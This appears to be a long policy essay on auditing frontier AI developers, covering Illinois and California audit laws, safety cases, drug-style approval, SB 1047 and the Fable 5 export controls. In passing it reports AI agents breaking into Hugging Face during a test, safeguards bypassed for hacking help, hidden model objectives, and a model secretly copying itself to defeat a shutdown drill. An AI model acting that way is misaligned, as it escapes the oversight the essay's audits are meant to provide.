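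The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The Attorney General and the emergency management agency also receive the redacted version.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. These sums are small for companies that by definition have revenue above $500 million, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of their revenue. A company that skipped its first audit would risk a fine about equal to what Brundage and colleagues estimate a second-level audit costs. An unfavourable report doesn't stop a company from selling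 its model, and private citizens cannot sue under the act.

Illinois has avoided one of New York City's problems, which was that outsiders could not tell which employers needed an audit. Large developers have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the published audits. A developer that fails to file would be missing from the list, but few companies are this large, and each faces a penalty of $1,000 for every day without a filing.

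### Models inside the company

Audits of a developer's controls can also cover models that the company uses only internally. An evaluation just before public release would examine these models too late or not at all. For example, OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, not serving customers, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The Illinois framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. It normally sends the state a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months. An auditor can check whether those reviews took place, who attended and whether the summary left out a worrying result.

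Much of this evidence comes from employees. The act protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to act. It does not list outside auditors, so an employee who tells only the auditor that the safety team backdated its approvals may have to rely on other laws for protection. Amending the act to add auditors would be simple, and useful after the recent dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

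The audit also doesn't have to determine whether a developer reported incidents on time. It covers compliance with the section on frameworks and public reports, but the requirement to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor could still examine how the framework handles incidents. However, Illinois would expect any federal rules it accepted as a substitute for its own to include audits of incident reporting.

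### California's auditors

Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. California will register them, but its law does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

Both California laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must submit their standard operating procedure and explain the basis for any claims they make about their methods' accuracy. This could encourage them to measure their error rates, although they may redact trade secrets and don't have to make accuracy claims.

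Registered auditors may not assess their own work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the company within the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors going to work for companies they have audited is weaker. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. Someone hoping to join a developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

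SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The state will designate auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable metrics and methods. Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they intend to use, so the state can designate organisations before it has settled on a single way to test a model. The state must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

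Companies have some reason to commission these audits voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case but not conclusive. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, although the exact meaning is unclear. The public may learn little from the audit, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to publish it.

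Governor Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, and nine days later he brought forward several of their deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The state must now publish the criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must also set up the register of auditors and start registering them by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than the law required. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

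The order also asked for advice on making independent verification mandatory. One option was to place verification organisations inside developers' offices to conduct periodic audits and evaluations. Another was to have them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law.

In November, the four experts who advised the state went further and recommended that California set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also suggested officials consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing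 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so removing fees would not by itself remove this pressure from auditors who depend on a company's invitation.

None of these recommendations is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom announced plans for another executive order to help state agencies prepare for new AI bills, one of which would set safety standards and mandate evaluations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on standards and independent verification.

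### Hiring auditors before the standards exist

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying it out, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

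An auditor hired in December can still do useful work in January. They can check whether the company's new safety team exists, how many people it has, and whether it can delay a release without permission from the managers who want to ship. They can list the company's existing controls and look for flaws in their design. Companies covered by California's SB 53 have already published safety frameworks, so the auditor can also compare what each company promised with what it did in 2026. Last year's test logs are still informative even though a new standard is coming.

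But the auditor cannot yet conclude that a company meets the minimum standards. Even after the standards appear, testing will take time. An auditor could examine the design of a new control in February, but cannot sample its operation until the company has used it. If the standards require a monthly review of internal models from February, the company will have done only three reviews by the end of April. To test a control that operates once a year, the auditor might need a drill or have to wait until 2028.

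Hiring first also creates two practical risks. A company might choose an auditor who is good at cybersecurity and then find that the standards are mostly about biological weapons. Or it might ask the auditor to help design its new controls in January and audit them in the summer, and so check their own work. California will forbid registered auditors to do this, but its register may not open until December 2027. The companies could avoid the second risk by hiring one firm to advise them and another to audit them.

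Because the pledge sets no deadline for the audits themselves, a company could keep it by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no report a year later. Publishing the contract's scope and a date for the first report would make the pledge much easier to check.

### Following a weak procedure perfectly

The main advantage of a controls audit is that people can already do most of it. Accountants, lawyers and security specialists know how to read logs, interview staff and trace approvals. Brundage and colleagues expected that by mid-2026 it would be feasible for audits to confirm that a company followed its release procedure. Developers would need fewer of the scarce experts who can test a model for dangerous abilities, though someone on the team would still have to understand what the safety tests are for.

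The main weakness of auditing controls is that a company can follow a bad procedure perfectly. Suppose one developer always runs its safety test, but the test catches only 20% of dangerous models. Another has a test that catches 90% but forgets to run it one time in ten. The second developer catches 81% of dangerous models, yet its audit report lists repeated violations while the first developer's report is clean. A customer who compared only the reports would choose the developer that misses more dangerous models.

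Google's privacy assessment had the same weakness, and the Illinois act also leaves many important choices to the developer. For example, it requires each framework to describe how the company defines thresholds for dangerous abilities, but doesn't set them. A company could decide that a model is dangerous only if it designs a working biological weapon without human help, then show that none of its models has done so.

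The penalties may even encourage developers to promise less. A developer that promises 20 safety tests and completes 18 has broken its framework and risks a fine. If it had promised and completed only 10, it would have complied. Companies have reasons to promise more, including their reputations and the expectations of customers and insurers. Illinois also requires developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and justify it, which prevents them from quietly weakening it but does not address a framework that was weak from the start.

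### Letting auditors judge the procedure

Supporters of controls audits can answer that auditors also test a control's design, so an auditor who finds a useless safety test should be able to say so. Whether they can depends on the audit's legal objective. If it is to check that the company keeps to its framework, the auditor can criticise an approval process that lets engineers skip the tests, but has no clear mandate to criticise the tests themselves. The quality of the tests becomes central if the objective is instead to keep the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

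| Measure | Who has to have an audit | What the auditor compares the company with | Can the auditor judge the safety procedure itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The act and the company's own framework | Only in part |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | State law, and internal standards within the audit's scope | Only as far as state law or the audit contract provides |
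| California's November 2026 recommendations | AI companies, if legislators adopt them | Baseline standards set by the state | Yes, against those standards |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | Depends on the standards |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Developers of advanced AI | The company's risk report and the evaluator's own view of the risk | Yes |

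Illinois is the hardest case to classify. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail, which could include their design, but the report's recommendations are about how the company can better ensure compliance. The act does not directly require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Auditors may still have to examine claims about the model itself, because the section they audit also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, an auditor reporting on compliance with the whole section arguably has to consider whether that statement was misleading. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would only have to examine whether the company had reasonable grounds for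 its claim, not prove that the model lacks the ability. A company whose evidence consisted of 50 unanswered prompts would struggle to show that it had such grounds. The act doesn't settle whether auditors must examine these statements, and they may read their duties more narrowly.

California considered giving auditors a much wider task. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version of the bill under which a state commission would have written "advanced safety standards". Auditors would have used them to assess whether a company's safeguards were adequate and whether the level of risk was appropriate for the system's purpose. Technology trade associations opposed that version, and several AI safety groups supported it. Legislators removed the standards before passing the bill at the end of August, and the law confines covered audits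 to controls. Independent verification organisations will still be selected for their skill at assessing risk, so California will have a list of organisations qualified to do more than its covered audits involve.

Anthropic's proposal, which the committee quotes, shows what a law could require. An independent evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's rigour, redactions and main conclusions about risk, stating any disagreement. The developer could protect confidential information but could not generally prevent the evaluator from publishing criticism. Anthropic already lets METR do similar work, so the rule would probably burden it less than some of its competitors, but that isn't an objection to the design.

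A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go beyond auditing controls and require independent evaluations of the models every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI has supported a narrower version.

Auditors who judge a developer's procedures face some of the same difficulty as auditors who test the model. For example, they could not certify that a test for hidden objectives is adequate without knowing how often it misses objectives that arise naturally. It is easier to identify an inadequate procedure. If a company tests only the public version of a model while its employees use a version without safeguards, an auditor can call the procedure inadequate without knowing what an adequate one would be. A law could therefore let auditors report deficient procedures without requiring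 them to certify any procedure as sufficient.

Even a straightforward control can depend on an unverified claim about the model. In his order, Newsom asked whether developers should have to build a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an independent organisation regularly verify that it works. In a drill, an auditor could time how long the staff took to shut down every copy of the model on the company's list. The drill would still succeed if the model had secretly copied itself to a computer elsewhere.

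## Requiring proof that auditors cannot yet give

A legislature can also set a safety standard in law and leave companies to find a way to meet it. If nobody knows how to meet it yet, companies have to invent a way or stay off the market. Lawyers call this kind of statute technology-forcing. A company can obey even an impossible standard by not selling the product, so whether the standard produces the missing technology matters more than whether companies can comply. The best-known test of whether such a law produces new technology involved car exhaust.

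### The 90% cut

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. Nitrogen oxide emissions had to fall by 90% a year later. Congress based these figures on rough estimates of how clean the air had to be to protect people's health, not on what engineers could build. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the bill through the Senate, said that Congress's first job was to establish what public health required, whether or not it looked feasible.

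No mass-produced car could meet the standards. Engineers had built catalytic converters, which make exhaust gases less harmful, but lead in petrol ruined them, and nobody had shown that one would last the 50,000 miles the law required. A manufacturer could be fined up to $10,000, more than most new cars cost, for each car it sold that did not meet the standards.

Congress also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant a one-year extension if the extension was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith and had established that the technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not contradict that conclusion.

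The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the first requests in 1972, and the manufacturers sued. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency. The court held that the manufacturers had to show that the technology was unavailable, but the Academy had also concluded that it was, so the EPA needed good support for predicting otherwise. The agency had adjusted test-car results using assumptions about matters such as fuel and wear, and had not shown that the adjustments were reliable.

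The court also compared the two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly refused an extension, a major manufacturer might have to stop selling cars, and many people would lose their jobs. If it wrongly granted one, the air would be somewhat dirtier for a year, though interim standards could limit the added pollution. Ruckelshaus then granted the extension, the first of several, with interim standards strict enough that many 1975 models had catalytic converters anyway.

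| Pollutant | Original model year for the 90% cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | The standard took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | The standard took effect in 1981, with temporary waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Congress settled for 1 gram a mile in 1981; the original 0.4 grams was phased in from 1994 |

The law failed to meet its own deadlines. But the EPA says new cars are now roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants, and manufacturers probably would not have fitted catalysts to most American cars by the late 1970s if Congress had required only what they could already do.

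### A reading before a remedy

It helped that chemists had studied catalysts for decades, and that firms hoping to sell converters had an incentive to contradict carmakers who called the standards impossible. The EPA also had few carmakers to monitor and could make oil companies sell unleaded petrol.

Most important, regulators could measure emissions before anyone could cut them. A technician could run a car through a set driving pattern on rollers, collect the exhaust and measure the pollutants in it. So everyone knew how far each prototype was from the standard, and a company could not pass the test by making a persuasive argument.

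Some claims about AI are similar. Suppose skilled testers, given ten hours, get past a model's safeguards in half of their attempts to get help with hacking. A law could give developers three years to cut that rate to 5%. The measure would be cruder than grams per mile, and the testers would have to keep improving, but a regulator could tell whether developers were making progress.

A claim that a model has no hidden objective is different, because auditors cannot yet measure whether it is true. A deadline would still put pressure on developers, but they could respond with evidence that only looks convincing. A legislature could instead require progress on measurement, for instance by making developers fund methods that find 90% of the objectives that other laboratories plant in test models. Auditors can already check whether a method meets that target, although meeting it would not show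 how well the method finds objectives that arise by accident.

Even a good measurement can be cheated. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with on-board instruments during ordinary drives. AI auditors can similarly check records of real conversations for misbehaviour, but they can't use those records to detect an objective that the model has not yet acted on.

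The court's comparison of mistakes may also give a different result for AI. A year of dirtier air was a limited harm, so delay was the less harmful mistake. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, wrongly allowing its release could be far worse than wrongly holding it back for a year. For a model whose plausible harms are small and reversible, the court's reasoning would still support an extension.

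### Asking the developer for the argument

Under most product laws, the government must show that a product is dangerous before it can act. A legislature can reverse this burden of proof and make the company show that its product is safe. Requiring a safety case is one established way to do this.

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. The operator chooses how to argue that the installation is safe, and that flexibility would suit AI, where the science keeps changing. One developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Another might argue that its safeguards contain the ability and that nobody can steal the weights. An auditor can then identify which step of the argument lacks support.

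A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had flown for decades.

When testers fail to get a dangerous result from a model, the developer concludes that the model is probably not dangerous. That conclusion follows only if several assumptions are true. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to list these assumptions, defend them in public where this is safe, and submit the defence to outside experts. The paper discusses three assumptions behind tests of an existing model and whether anyone could justify them.

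| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every way it could cause serious harm | Perhaps, though well-resourced attackers such as states make this hard | Much harder, since the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps, if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how |
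| Testers drew out the model's full abilities | Perhaps, if they have more access than users | Unclear how |

Developers also use tests to predict whether the next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, lesser abilities that should appear first, and plan to stop when they find one. For example, a model might have to write simple programs before it can write a complicated one with a hidden flaw. This plan depends on seven further assumptions, including that the precursor comes first and that the dangerous ability follows slowly enough for people to react. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can yet rigorously justify either of those two. They are more hopeful about tracking what goes into each model, such as computing power and data, if the law requires developers to report these inputs honestly.

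A safety case can leave a large risk even when none of its steps is obviously weak. Suppose each of the seven assumptions has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.95⁷, or about 70%. For 99% confidence in the whole set, each would need a probability of about 99.86%. Real assumptions are not independent, and if they tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all seven hold is higher than this calculation suggests.

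Barnett and Thiergart suggest that development should stop if tests reveal too much danger, or if the developer's justifications are missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, experts would have to judge it very likely that the assumptions hold. The paper argues that several of these assumptions cannot be justified today. Applying the rule strictly to models that might act autonomously would therefore probably stop frontier development until the science improved. Barnett and Thiergart might not see this as a flaw, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, has campaigned for a halt.

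A legislature could adopt the list without the halt. Developers can write down their assumptions now, and outside experts can say which ones lack evidence, which is far easier than testing whether each is true. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes something closer to this. Its "Validity Case" requires a company to support its claim with evidence, and others may rely on the claim only as far as the evidence supports it. It also gives people an effective way to challenge and correct the result. The assessor decides how much evidence to demand based on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. A company could use a CV-sorting tool on evidence that would be inadequate for a model that might help with weapons. This flexibility means that two assessors could reasonably demand different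 amounts of evidence for the same system.

### Where drug approval fits badly

Drug regulation is the usual precedent for making companies prove a product is safe before they sell it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether this model would transfer to frontier AI. It defines "approval regulation" as a system in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

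Testing rules and the agency's veto are stronger together than either is alone. The veto leads companies to run more tests and follow the agency's methods more closely. A drug company earns most of its profit from new products, so it also has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. Regulators can write demanding testing rules largely because they need the results to make their decisions. These effects favour a mandate with consequences. An AI developer that expects to release a new model every few months would have the same reason to keep the regulator's trust.

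But AI only partly meets the conditions that drug approval depends on. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so doctors can pool their experience of it. Customers and other companies alter AI models by training them further or connecting them to tools, so a report on one version may be of little use in judging another. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

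An AI model can also be dangerous before anyone applies for approval. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt people because it stays on the shelf, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to come before a large training run. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which supports their concern.

Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Researchers have long studied liver damage from medicines, for example, and can measure it and estimate how often it will occur. For frontier AI, regulators often can't assign probabilities to the harms they have thought of, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Similarly, bank stress tests before 2008 did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell caution, however, that a regulator that can imagine the end of the world should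 not automatically choose the most restrictive rule.

Regulators would also have to monitor the companies. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even drug regulators struggle to get companies to finish promised studies once they can no longer withhold approval. In one study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after the drugs' approval in 2008. If a model is released before the difficult claims about it are verified, that verification could also go unfinished.

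Finally, the regulator has to know who is developing a model. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected this to become harder as training gets cheaper. Very large training runs are easier to detect because they use so much computing power, and having only a few leading developers would help too.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that better tests, new institutions or changes in the industry could supply the conditions that approval of AI now lacks. Until then, a regulator with a veto and no reliable test would have to decide by judgement, and developers would find it hard to predict or challenge the decision.

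### How California dropped assurance

California came close to requiring proof of safety. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first version required developers to determine before training whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model would have a hazardous ability, such as making it much easier to create a weapon that causes mass casualties. Developers also had to allow a safety margin and consider how others might later modify the model.

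A developer that could not rule this out was still allowed to train the model, but only under stricter duties, including security measures and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to certify its compliance to a new state agency each year, under penalty of perjury.

Opponents objected that no developer could honestly give such an assurance, because testing is limited and a model with public weights is easy to modify. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that developers cannot predict every possible use of their models. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred, and instead to hold companies responsible if poor precautions led to a catastrophe.

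The objection about assurance was largely right about what tests could show. It described the bill less accurately, because under the first version a company could avoid the stricter duties by proving its model harmless. The main difficulty was the ban on release, since nobody had defined how much remaining risk was unreasonable and a company that guessed wrong could end up in court.

Legislators amended the bill repeatedly. By the summer it required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and in August this became a duty to take "reasonable care". The change matters for auditors because they can compare what a developer did with what other careful developers do, whereas assurance depends on what the model will do, which may be unknowable. The amendments also removed the new agency and the threat of perjury, and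 limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to do | Exclude a hazardous ability or accept stricter duties | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who checked compliance | The developer, in a yearly certificate | An outside auditor, every year from 2026 | No required auditor |
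| Could the law forbid a release? | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remained | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remained | No |

The final version of the bill would still have required developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and to publish a redacted report. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Besides asking for more evidence, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

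SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, kept the parts that needed no new science. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not retaliate against employees who warn of serious dangers. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The law still requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. California therefore dropped both the ban on release, which was the hardest provision to meet, and the audit, which by then mostly checked the developer's conduct. The Illinois audit requirement shows that a legislature could have kept the audit without the ban.

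### Blocking a model without a published test

The federal government had no law requiring proof of safety, but it took two models off the market in June 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that President Trump's executive order of 2 June said nothing in it authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models. The order asked agencies to design a voluntary programme for developers to share advanced models before release. It also set up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which, according to the article, is the foundation a workable mandatory system would need.

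Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees, according to Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

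Anthropic replied that other models already on sale could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. They may have been right, but there was no public standard to settle the question. A published test could have measured, for instance, how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with other available models. A senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

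The restrictions ended through private negotiation, much as they had begun. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Other developers could not tell from this what they would have to show to avoid the same restrictions.

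On the day that Lutnick eased the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model broadly after the administration gave approval in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center is a progressive think tank that often criticises the president, but people with other politics also concluded that the arrangement amounted to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, treats these events as confirmation of its writer's prediction, made when the order was signed, that the voluntary programme would become involuntary preapproval.

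The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it.

Some secrecy is defensible, because developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, and a detailed test for hacking ability might help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the testing benchmarks classified while publishing a threshold, in computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The Atlantic Council article goes further and proposes publishing the criteria for restricting a model, the notice period and the appeal process. An emergency order would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would expire after 30 days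 unless the government produced new evidence.

The same article warns that, in any system that relies on voluntary testing, a company may stop sharing information with evaluators if that information can trigger a ban. A mandate with a fixed duty to disclose would at least remove that choice.

Export controls gave the government even more discretion than a licensing law would have. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* argues that the useful question is how much discretion a form of regulation gives officials, and that national security tools give them a great deal. A difficult claim left out of audit law can therefore still affect a release, because officials who are worried about it may act anyway, with less evidence and no obligation to explain themselves.

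### Amodei's proposal

Two days before the Commerce Department acted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a similar legal power. He wrote that frontier models should be tested and audited like aeroplanes, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fall short (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Amodei, though, wanted the block to follow from a failed mandatory test.

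In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined possible legislation. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test and audit models and could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that exceeded certain ability thresholds without matching safeguards.

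The last of these would reverse the burden of proof, since a developer would need adequate safeguards before it could go on. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, reports that OpenAI's leaders similarly suggested the same day that laboratories should prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. A developer could offer the results of attempted break-ins and attacks as evidence of its safeguards against theft or misuse. It could offer much less evidence on loss of control over a very capable model, and the legislation would have to say whether that was enough.

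David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that ask for them. Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Sacks also accused Anthropic of lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary that puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. A start-up that adapted an openly available model above the 10²⁵ threshold might then face all the rules.

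If Sacks has described the threshold correctly, this is a good objection to it, but a legislature can answer it without dropping the tests. It could, for instance, exempt companies with lower revenue, as Illinois does. Such an exemption is risky, though, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

Other critics found the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would not require an auditor to certify that such a system was safe, but someone would still have to determine which systems were too powerful, and the best models' abilities are already hard to measure with existing tests.

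The criticism most relevant to audits came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports much of the plan. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. The big developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, so requiring these tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Evaluators inside the companies might help, but Mowshowitz thinks developers have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

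Anthropic has already voluntarily postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day trial period after training, during which it won't use a new model for research on the next one's abilities. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of how the company would find out that AI can't be built safely.

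## Making a temporary limit expire

If auditors can't yet verify a claim, a legislature may leave it out of the audit and plan to add it once they can. Such plans can easily lapse. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets no end date for the "initial phase" in which it restricts outside assessment. Lawmakers have set similar limits in other fields, and four of them have a long enough record to study.

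| | Original limit | Reason given | What happened to verification | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | The 1963 treaty left out underground explosions | Instruments might mistake them for earthquakes | By the late 1960s it was as good as the US had wanted in 1963 | A 1996 treaty bans all tests but is not in force |
| Company accounts | Smaller US companies got extra time before auditors had to report on their internal controls | Cost and lack of preparation | Auditors already did this work at larger companies | Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010 |
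| Sustainability reports | The EU required only limited assurance at first | A higher level might not yet be feasible | The EU dropped the higher level without citing a feasibility study | It stayed |
| Cancer-causing residues in food | A drug was acceptable if approved tests found no residue | Congress wanted to allow drugs that left nothing in the meat | Instruments became much more sensitive | The rule tightened until regulators replaced it with a fixed level of risk |

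### Underground nuclear tests

Fallout from nuclear tests led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to discuss a ban in the 1950s. Experts who met in Geneva in 1958 agreed that instruments could readily detect explosions in the air or the sea. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

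Some early estimates were far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. The true number turned out to be about zero. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious events, so high estimates made it seem that a test ban would require many inspections. In the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whose government feared espionage, would accept only 2 or 3.

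In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They declared in the preamble, which the US National Archives reproduces, that they were "determined to continue negotiations" on ending all tests, but they set no date.

The science improved quickly. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government spent about that much. The resulting research programme, Project VELA, included a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Seismologists also learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing two kinds of wave. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large.

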